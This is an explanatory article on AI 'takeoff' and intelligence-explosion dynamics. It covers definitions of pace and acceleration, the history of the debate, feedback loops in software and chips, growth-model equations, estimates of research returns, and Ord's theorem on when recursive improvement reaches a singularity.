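# Maximum-acceleration phases in transformative AI: how they would work, whether they can be foreseen or controlled, and why some think the danger lasts

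## What is a maximum-acceleration phase?

A maximum-acceleration phase is the period when progress in artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up most sharply because AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI. The term is not established, and people who write about the same events use "takeoff", "intelligence explosion" or "recursive self-improvement", which differ slightly in meaning. All of them involve a loop in which researchers build an AI system, the system helps them build its successor, and the successor helps even more.

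The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century. For decades it mattered little in practice, because no AI system could do much of an AI researcher's job. But AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). People still disagree about how far the loop can go, partly because they use the same words for different things.

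### Basic terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Davidson (2023), in the *Takeoff speeds report*, gives the example of a roughly tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years; at 30% a year it would double in under three. The definition depends on effects, not ability, so a highly capable system that regulators confined to a laboratory would not be transformative. Davidson uses a separate term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for AI that can perform virtually every cognitive task a human can.

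Compute is the hardware and running time that developers use to train AI, run it and carry out experiments. Hardware progress means more or better chips, such as those from a new chip factory. Software progress covers the rest: better data, algorithms, code and research processes. A training method that gets the same result from half the computation is one example. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved AI system to help develop the next one almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. This is why much of the recent literature concentrates on a software intelligence explosion, which better software would produce without more or better chips.

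The pace of progress is the number of years of progress, at some stated earlier rate, that the field makes in one calendar year. At a pace of 10x, the field makes a year's worth of progress in about five weeks. Pace is easy to confuse with labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. If a laboratory's staff complete their tasks three times as fast, that alone does not triple its rate of progress, because the same computers still limit its experiments.

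Any figure for the pace of progress depends on the measure and the baseline, and changing the baseline can change the figure a great deal. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, reports the company's estimates of how much growth sped up on one index of general ability. The estimate is about 1.9 times if one earlier model's release is taken as the turning point, and about 4.3 times if the next model's release is used instead.

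### Level, pace and acceleration

Three quantities describe AI progress: how capable AI is, how fast that capability is rising, and how fast that rate is changing. They are related in the same way as distance, speed and acceleration. When people talk about "explosive progress", they may mean any of the three.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) distinguishes the growth rate of a quantity from its relative growth rate, which is growth divided by the size already reached. Suppose that software efficiency doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. The yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, so absolute growth keeps speeding up while the relative growth rate stays constant. Counting in years of progress at an earlier rate follows the relative measure, at least for a quantity that has been growing in this way. One doubling a year is a pace of 1x, however many doublings came before,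 and acceleration begins only when the doublings come closer together. By this standard a field can improve enormously for a decade without accelerating, and Chan and colleagues describe the last few years of AI in roughly this way, as rapid but largely steady.

An invented example shows how the quantities come apart. Take seven successive half-years with paces of 1, 1.2, 2, 5, 9, 10 and 6.

| Half-year | Pace | Progress made (years' worth) | Total so far (years' worth) | Change in pace | New pace ÷ old pace |
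|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | +0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.1 | +0.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.6 | +3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 4.5 | 9.1 | +4 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 5.0 | 14.1 | +1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 6 | 3.0 | 17.1 | −4 | 0.6 |

The pace peaks at 10, in the sixth half-year. Acceleration peaks earlier, but when depends on how it is measured. The largest absolute rise is from 5 to 9, while the largest proportional rise, from 2 to 5, comes half a year before that.

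Which measure is better depends on the purpose. A regulator might plan each half-year on the assumption that the previous half-year's pace will hold. When the pace rises from 2 to 5, she expects one year's worth of progress and gets two and a half, which is her largest error as a ratio. When it rises from 5 to 9, she expects two and a half years' worth and gets four and a half, which is her largest error in absolute terms. The first step matters more for judging how badly a forecast can fail, and the second for judging how much unplanned-for capability can arrive at once. Averaged over whole years, the paces for the first six half-years are 1.1, 3.5 and 9.5, and these averages don't show which half-year the jump came in.

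The level keeps climbing throughout. In the last half-year the pace has dropped by 40%, but the field makes more progress in those six months than in the first eighteen. When the steepest proportional rise begins, about 88% of the total progress still lies ahead. Rapid change therefore continues after a maximum-acceleration phase ends, and most of it may come well after that point.

### How the phrase maps onto the usual terms

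LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the debate, defines "takeoff" as AI's progress from some threshold, often human-level ability, to a superintelligent system capable of controlling the fate of civilisation. A "soft" takeoff lasts years or decades, while a "hard" takeoff, also called "FOOM" on the forum, lasts minutes, days or months.

"Intelligence explosion" is a narrower term because it requires AI itself to drive the acceleration, but writers differ on how extreme the acceleration must be. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In a 2023 survey, which Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) quotes in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, machine-learning researchers answered a question about a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. *Takeoff Speeds and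 Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, has the most demanding definition, which requires the rate of progress to approach the vertical over a large range. The history in the table easily meets the first definition, with five years' worth of progress in its sixth half-year. It would just miss the second even if technology in general had moved as fast as AI, and it falls far short of the third.

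"Recursive self-improvement" refers to the loop itself. Ord uses the term very inclusively, for cases in which humans still do almost all of the work, cases in which AI does everything, and loops whose gains soon fade, so it doesn't imply any particular outcome. A maximum-acceleration phase doesn't require an explosion either. If the loop raised the pace from 1x to 2x and then stalled, there would still be a period when the pace rose most steeply, though probably few people would worry about it.

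### Where the idea comes from

Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that once machines had begun to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1959 and called it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Ord observes that the argument leaves one step implicit, that the process repeats, with the first machine designing a second, the second a third, and so on.

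Good's argument also doesn't specify a speed. It would hold just as well if every machine needed twenty years to design the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question of speed in a long exchange that began in 2008 and became known as the Foom Debate. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson doubted that one project could rapidly match the capacity of everyone else put together. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, recounts that Hanson also asked why the argument would not apply equally to other tools that help people make better tools. Yudkowsky later recast his side, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, as a problem about the returns a mind gets from reinvesting its intelligence in becoming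 more intelligent.

Bostrom's 2014 book standardized the vocabulary. He classified takeoffs by how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He called the point beyond which the system's own work, rather than outsiders' work, drives most of its improvement "crossover".

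In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed replacing duration with a test that could in principle be settled using economic statistics. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The idea is that AI would have a large effect for several years before it had an overwhelming one. Davidson focuses on the ratio between successive doubling times, which underlies this test. If the economy's doubling time fell from 24 years to 8, then to 2, then to 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow.

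AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two candidates, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The industrial revolution was not one of them. In the data that Davidson uses, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3. So a takeoff could be "slow" in Christiano's sense and still be as disruptive as industrialisation, while happening many times faster.

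### Fast or slow, smooth or sudden

When Christiano calls a takeoff "slow", he mostly means that it is smooth, which has caused a good deal of confusion. Progress is fast if much changes in a given time, and discontinuous if a system appears that is far better than the earlier trend would have led anyone to expect. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats an intelligence explosion and a discontinuity as separate possibilities, which yields four combinations, and sorts the main disputants among them. Yudkowsky expects both, while Christiano expects an explosion without a discontinuity. Hanson and a sceptic both expect neither, but Hanson is listed as expecting an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, whereas the sceptic expects doubling times of years or longer. Hanson's position is perhaps the clearest evidence that speed and continuity are separate questions, because he expects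 extremely fast growth without a discontinuity or an explosion.

A smooth takeoff may even arrive sooner than a sudden one. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argues that smooth progress means developers will have useful AI at every stage and will use it to build the next, whereas in a sudden takeoff AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. He proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because he fears that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have more time.

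Yudkowsky objected to an earlier version of this point in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a debate over Christiano's essay. Christiano had written that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Under slow takeoff, large effects do come earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but Yudkowsky replied that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect those effects at a later date. The two claims are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Davidson notes that if everyone agreed on how much computation AGI requires, a faster takeoff would mean a longer wait for AGI, since earlier systems would have done less to speed up the work. But people who expect sharp takeoffs often disagree with others about that requirement too.

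Christiano and Yudkowsky's larger disagreement is about whether weaker AI systems will give a preview of what stronger ones will do. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agrees that the slightly worse AI will come first but denies that it will have nearly as much impact. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, its uranium pile was almost self-sustaining but produced no useful power. He also notes that chimpanzees share most of the machinery of the human brain but have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will optimise each AI system to be useful.

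The chimpanzee comparison seems good evidence that small changes in design can have very large effects. It is weaker evidence about how often they do, because it rests on a single transition that nobody directed, whereas AI developers have strong reasons to sell intermediate versions. But Yudkowsky is still right on the narrower point that a process can be continuous in one quantity and abrupt in another.

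Economic output is an example. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. Suppose the AI-driven part starts at 1% and quadruples every year, while the rest stays constant. From a starting value of 100, total output would be 103 after one year, 115 after two, 163 after three and 355 after four. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, without having doubled over any four-year period before then. This takeoff would count as "fast" by Christiano's test, although the AI-driven part grew at a constant rate throughout.

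### Where a takeoff begins and ends

There is no agreement on when a takeoff starts or ends. Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in AI's capabilities from a takeoff in its impact on the world. He mostly measures the capabilities takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He measures the impact takeoff as the time it takes world economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. He acknowledges that these endpoints are fairly arbitrary. The two takeoffs can also proceed at different speeds. Regulation might delay the economic effects of a sudden gain in capabilities for decades, or firms might adopt advanced systems much more readily than early ones, making the impact takeoff faster than the capabilities takeoff.

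The choice of endpoints alone can determine whether a takeoff counts as soft or hard. In the invented history, the climb from nothing to 14.1 years' worth of progress takes three years. An observer who starts the clock at 2.1 years' worth will report a takeoff of eighteen months, and one who starts it at 9.1 will report six months. On LessWrong's definitions, the three-year takeoff is soft and the six-month one is hard, even though both are measured from the same history. Statements such as "takeoff will be fast" are therefore nearly useless unless the speaker gives the start and end points.

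Starting at human-level AI, as Bostrom does, also leaves out any acceleration on the way there, and the feedback loop can begin long before that point. *Superintelligence 6* gives a deliberately modest example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is real but too small for anyone to notice. It grows with the share of the work that the tool can do, and there is no sharp line between when it is negligible and when it matters.

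AI could accelerate its own development before it becomes transformative. To speed up AI research, it needs to be good at only one occupation, whereas transformative AI has to spread through farms, factories, hospitals and ministries. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other occupations, because the work is mainly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it. The steepest acceleration could therefore happen inside a few companies while the national accounts still showed ordinary growth.

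## How could AI research speed itself up?

Chan and colleagues divide the loop into two steps: better AI expands the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds AI that expands it further. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how much labour each turn of the loop adds, compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find.

### From better AI to more research labour

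A company can copy an AI system, but not a human researcher. Training a leading system takes far more computation than running one copy, so the computers that trained it can then run many copies. In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that the hardware needed to train a leading model at that time could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

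Chan and colleagues use a different method and get a larger number. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens amount to one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. With a tenfold error in either direction, the number would be between 2 million and 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands.

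The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will need about as much computation to run as today's systems, but they may need far more. Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. So the initial size of the automated workforce is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, although efficiency gains would increase it later.

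Better software can enlarge this workforce in two ways. A new method might halve the computation needed to run a system, so that the same chips can run twice as many copies. Or it might make each copy more capable, which is much harder to express as a number of researchers. Eth and Davidson count a capability improvement as a "doubling" of software if it raises the AI systems' total cognitive output as much as doubling their efficiency would. This definition puts both kinds of progress on one scale, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the gain from a more capable system.

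When AI first takes over the research, the sudden increase in labour would probably cause a one-off jump in the pace of progress. Eth and Davidson roughly guess that software efficiency, which they estimate was doubling about every six months, would begin to double every month or two. This jump could happen even if progress slowed down afterwards. Progress would keep accelerating only if the gains from better AI kept outweighing the rising difficulty of the research.

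### The three loops

AI can speed up its own development through chips as well as software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other techniques that get more out of existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds machines that TSMC uses). In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

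| Loop | What improves | Main delay | Estimated chance that the loop alone would accelerate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data, training methods | About 3 months to train a new leading model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Quality of chips | Many months to put new technology into factories and build up a stock of chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Number of chips | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

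The main reason to expect the software loop to be the quickest is that its delays are shorter. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but one good chip makes little difference. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has been doubling roughly every 12 months, and Davidson and colleagues infer that the industry would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist. By contrast, developers can make some software improvements without a new model, by adjusting an existing one or giving it better tools.

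Software research is also likely to be the first of the three to be fully automated, since it is digital and AI companies have the data on it. Much of the knowledge in chip research is held by other companies and passed from master to apprentice, and many of the experiments are physical. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

Davidson and colleagues nevertheless think the slower loops are the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories if raw materials hold out, and better robots make the growth faster still. For chip technology, they cite historical data in which computation per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of research inputs, although those inputs included equipment as well as labour. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and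 chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. These probabilities are judgements based on a few historical trends, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

Even if the software loop stalls, new chips could still drive a slower acceleration later. Better chips would also allow some further software progress by making previously impractical methods usable. But a software acceleration would come first and give the least warning, and most of the mathematical models isolate it by holding the stock of chips fixed.

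### When the loop accelerates

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how a growing AI workforce can be offset by research getting harder. In the model, AI researchers write "papers", each containing the same amount of progress. One researcher starts out writing one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires 6 papers and the one after that 18, two researchers need three months for the first, and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

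If instead the second doubling requires only 3 papers and the third 4.5, they take one and a half months and a little over one month, respectively. If the pattern continues, all the later doublings fit into the eight months after full automation. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows if it takes more.

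The standard model expresses the same contest as an equation. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe technological progress in the whole economy:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is software efficiency, or how much useful work a given amount of computation does. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A is rising. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant representing each researcher's productivity.

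The exponent λ (lambda) shows how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. If it is 0.6, doubling the researchers multiplies output by only about 1.5, because they duplicate one another's work and need more coordination. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect. The exponent β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find, known as the "fishing-out" effect. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the absolute rate of improvement into a percentage rate:

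(dA/dt) / A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With β at 0.4 and a fixed staff, each doubling of A reduces the percentage growth rate by about 24%. A laboratory that never hired anyone would therefore improve its software by a smaller percentage each year. Progress has kept up its pace because the number of human researchers has grown.

Full automation changes what L depends on. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the compute available to run it, C, multiplied by how much work each unit of compute does, which is A. Ord puts L = CA into Jones's equation and obtains:

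dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Software efficiency (A) now affects its own growth in two ways. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides that rate by 2^β. With C held constant, the percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if the two are equal, in which case growth is exponential.

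Papers on this topic define r differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, which is 1+λ−β, while Eth and Davidson use it for the returns to research effort, which is λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so the threshold is the same, but they usually differ otherwise. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and Eth and Davidson's is 1.5. From here on, r means λ/β.

A modest difference in λ can determine whether successive doublings of efficiency get faster or slower. Suppose β is 0.4 and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long if λ is 0.6 and 1.07 times as long if λ is 0.3.

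| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r (λ/β) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.0 months | 6.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6.0 months | 7.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6.0 months | 11.2 months |
| Time for all ten | 35 months | 60 months | 84 months |

With λ at 0.6, the doubling times form an infinite, shrinking geometric series that adds up to 6/(1−0.87), or about 46 months. Taken literally, the model predicts infinite efficiency less than four years after full automation. Growth speeds up gradually for most of that time, and its rate reaches ten times the starting value after about 42 months, when software has become 100,000 times as efficient. The technology may well run into a limit before then, in which case the growth rate never gets that high.

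With λ at 0.3, every improvement still adds researchers, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress can still be fast while it slows, particularly if it starts with a jump. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and software efficiency is doubling every month when full automation arrives. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

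Their examples assume no stepping on toes, so λ is 1. This makes the acceleration sharper than r alone implies. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last if λ is 1, but 0.87 times as long if λ is 0.6, as in the table. r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. Much of the debate is about r, perhaps because it is easier to estimate, but estimating how long society would have to react also requires λ.

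### Why full automation isn't enough

I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. It doesn't necessarily follow, because λ in the equation may be smaller than β even when AI does all of the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection and generalize the condition to cover partial automation.

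They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They ask how much the rate of algorithmic improvement rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, counting every route from one to the other. If the total is above 1%, progress can accelerate without more human researchers or more compute. For a route with several links, they multiply the elasticities of the links, so one weak link weakens the whole route. For example, better algorithms might make AI more capable, and more capable AI might then find further improvements.

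The condition can be rewritten as a requirement that the product of three numbers exceed 1: the returns to research (r), the response of research effort to more capable AI, and the response of AI capability to better algorithms. Suppose r is 1.5, but a 1% rise in AI capability adds only 0.5% to effective research effort because people still do the hardest parts. Even if capability rises one-for-one with algorithmic efficiency, the product is 0.75 and progress doesn't sustain its own acceleration. An r above 1 is therefore enough only if the other two numbers are high enough, as the standard model assumes they will be under full automation.

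The links can also weaken over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which the condition holds for a while and then fails. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55% of the original amount. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5%, and no further improvement can bring it below half. Someone who measured only the improving process would see a hundredfold gain, even though training the whole model still took about half as much compute as before.

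Other processes also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half the chip's theoretical speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take many resources to test. They think AI will very likely help with some parts of training more than others, which makes at least some short-lived spurts likely too.

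### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so the estimates of r come from human research, which the same equation describes. If software efficiency and the number of researchers both grow at steady percentage rates, the added researchers must be exactly offsetting the growing difficulty of the research. The growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort is then λ/β. For example, if efficiency doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, r would be 2.

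Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied this reasoning to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort. They measured output using existing estimates of how quickly the computation or data needed for a given level of performance had fallen. Because they had only an average rate of improvement over time for each field, they combined the data with broad starting assumptions in a Bayesian analysis.

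Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across the three fields. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Earlier work by Epoch AI, the research group where Ho and Whitfill did their study, produced a similar spread. Eth and Davidson report that work's central estimates as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

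Paper counts are a crude measure of effort. Ho and Whitfill note that language models rely on "residual connections", a technique inspired by work in computer vision, so counting only language papers misses some of the effort behind their progress. Counting every vision paper as well would overstate that effort, because most contributed nothing to language models. The efficiency estimates are also weak, because they assume a constant rate of improvement. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have increased that rate.

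The two researchers also measured research effort a second way, using OpenAI's compute spending and staff size from 2022 to 2025. They put the continuous growth rate at about 1.3 a year for compute and about 0.85 for staff. Weighting compute at two-thirds and staff at one-third, roughly their shares of the research budget, gives a growth rate of about 1.15 for total research effort. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency, about 1.1, by this figure gives an r of about 0.96. This is much less favourable to acceleration than the figure from language papers, but the estimate leaves out everything OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere. If outside effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would raise r.

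Chan and colleagues use the paper-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. They average the central values for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates of software progress. The growth rate then rises tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. Rounding up to nine doublings, they get a total of about 17 months. The result holds only if r stays at this level and no other bottleneck emerges.

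The weakest number in this calculation is probably λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers increases progress by a factor of more than 2.6, which is hard to believe when researchers duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that such values are unrealistic and that they can't reliably estimate λ and β separately from their data, though they hope that the ratio is more reliable. But the timing also depends on λ itself. If r stays at Chan and colleagues' value of about 1.39, the time needed for the tenfold rise lengthens to about 23 months when λ is 1 and about 37 months when it is 0.6. On the other hand, the calculation starts from the present pace of software progress and leaves out any jump when the automated workforce first takes over.

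r might be higher than these estimates. Most of them leave out gains from adjusting a model after its main training or giving it better tools, and they may undervalue systems that become more capable as well as cheaper. Eth and Davidson suggest that correcting each of these omissions could raise r by a factor of up to two. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4, before allowing for fixed hardware.

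They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 when they hold hardware constant, because past software progress happened while researchers' compute for experiments was growing. Ho and Whitfill's adjustment is larger. In the simplest model in which labour and compute both contribute to research and compute stops growing, only labour's share of the contribution counts towards r. That share is about a third, which would reduce their range of 1.2 to 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. How much compute limits research is a separate dispute, but whether r is above or below 1 depends on it.

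The studies also estimate the efficiency of training AI systems, while the model needs the efficiency of running them. The assumption that labour grows in proportion to A is exact when A measures running efficiency, since halving the compute each copy needs allows twice as many copies. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable system, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is equivalent to. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that struggled to stay coherent, would probably have little impact on the world. Ord similarly argues that the standard model describes an explosion in the quantity of labour, not in intelligence. He considers it a kind of lower limit, because AI researchers could also work on intelligence whenever that would bring more progress.

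The historical data make acceleration after full automation plausible, but they don't show that it is more likely than not. The central estimates are mostly above 1, but the intervals are wide, and one reasonable adjustment for compute would move every estimate based on papers below 1. Davidson and colleagues' figure of about 50% for the software loop seems a fair reading of such weak evidence. They also cite a forecast by Davidson and Houlden of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

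### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the standard model, progress that accelerates at all becomes infinite at a definite date, as it does after 46 months in the worked example. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become literally infinite. Some limit that the model ignores must take effect before that date. He asks what shape the curve would have until then, and argues that two convenient assumptions have made a vertical rise look far more natural than it is.

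Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises as A rises, yet A is finite at every date. Models in which the rate of improvement depends on a fixed power of A exclude this possibility. Ord suggests that the A log A equation might arise if there are A researchers and each benefits slightly from the others' work, so that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number. He concedes that this case is narrow, and that a little duplicated work or a slight depletion of easy ideas could easily make growth slower than the equation implies.

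The more important assumption is that feedback is instantaneous. In a differential equation, even the smallest improvement speeds up research as soon as it appears. An actual AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help develop its successor. Ord calls the time each turn of this loop takes the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics. The doubling time depends on both the generation time and how much each turn achieves. If every turn took three months but brought ever larger gains, the doubling time would shrink towards zero while the generation time stayed at three months.

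Ord's theorem covers any loop that advances in steps of this kind. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive turns, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains in capability that they bring. There is a singularity if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The sum of all the turn lengths, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite.
- The sum of all the gains, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + …, is infinite.

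If the turn lengths add up to infinity, only a finite number of turns, each with a finite gain, can happen before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability can never rise by more than that sum, however many turns there are. But if the turn lengths have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many turns fit into a finite time and carry capability past every level.

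An example by Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer, meets both conditions. In 1985 he imagined AI systems doing the research that makes computers faster. If their first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one, because the AI researchers run on the faster computers and think twice as fast. The doubling after that takes half a year, then a quarter, and so on. The lengths 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time speed would have doubled infinitely many times.

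Adding a minimum generation time to the same example rules out the singularity but still allows very rapid growth. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make the new chips. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, for a total of 3¾ years, but every later one also takes a quarter of a year. Computing speed reaches 32 times its starting level at the four-year mark and then rises sixteenfold a year, remaining finite at every later date. After ten years it is more than 500 million times its starting level, compared with 32 times if every doubling had taken two years.

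A minimum generation time also doesn't necessarily cap the growth rate. In this example each turn brings one doubling, so growth settles into a fast but constant exponential. If the gain per turn also rose, growth could stay faster than exponential indefinitely without ever becoming infinite. Ord concludes that once the model includes delays, this kind of growth is the normal result of an accelerating loop, and a singularity is the special case.

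The lengths of the turns matter more to a singularity than the size of the gains. If the first turn takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the lengths shrink towards zero but their sum is infinite, so there can be no singularity however much capability grows at each turn. If the lengths shrink slightly faster, with the nth turn taking 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity even if the gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

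Eth and Davidson accept that months of training for each new system could slow the loop, but they point out that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could make a two-month training run three times shorter and leave a factor of ten for building a more powerful system. As long as each run is somewhat faster than the last, they say, training times could eventually approach zero. By Ord's theorem, a singularity would require the times to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Ever-shorter runs might not meet that condition, and they might level off at a week or a day instead of approaching zero. Even so, cutting a training run from two months to three weeks would speed up the loop considerably.

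Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum generation time. Generation times vary widely among the loops that contribute to AI progress. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, a better training method takes months, and a change in the software tools around a model takes seconds. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. A model that repeatedly redesigned its own tools would probably find some improvements and then run out, unless someone also improved the model.

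He sketches a plausible course of events in four stages. At first, human research drives exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs, making growth faster than exponential. Generation times then approach their minimum, and fully automated research continues at a high but roughly constant exponential rate. Finally, capability nears some upper limit and growth levels off. The maximum-acceleration phase falls within the second stage, when generation times are dropping fastest, and progress is fastest only after that.

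## What could slow the acceleration or end it?

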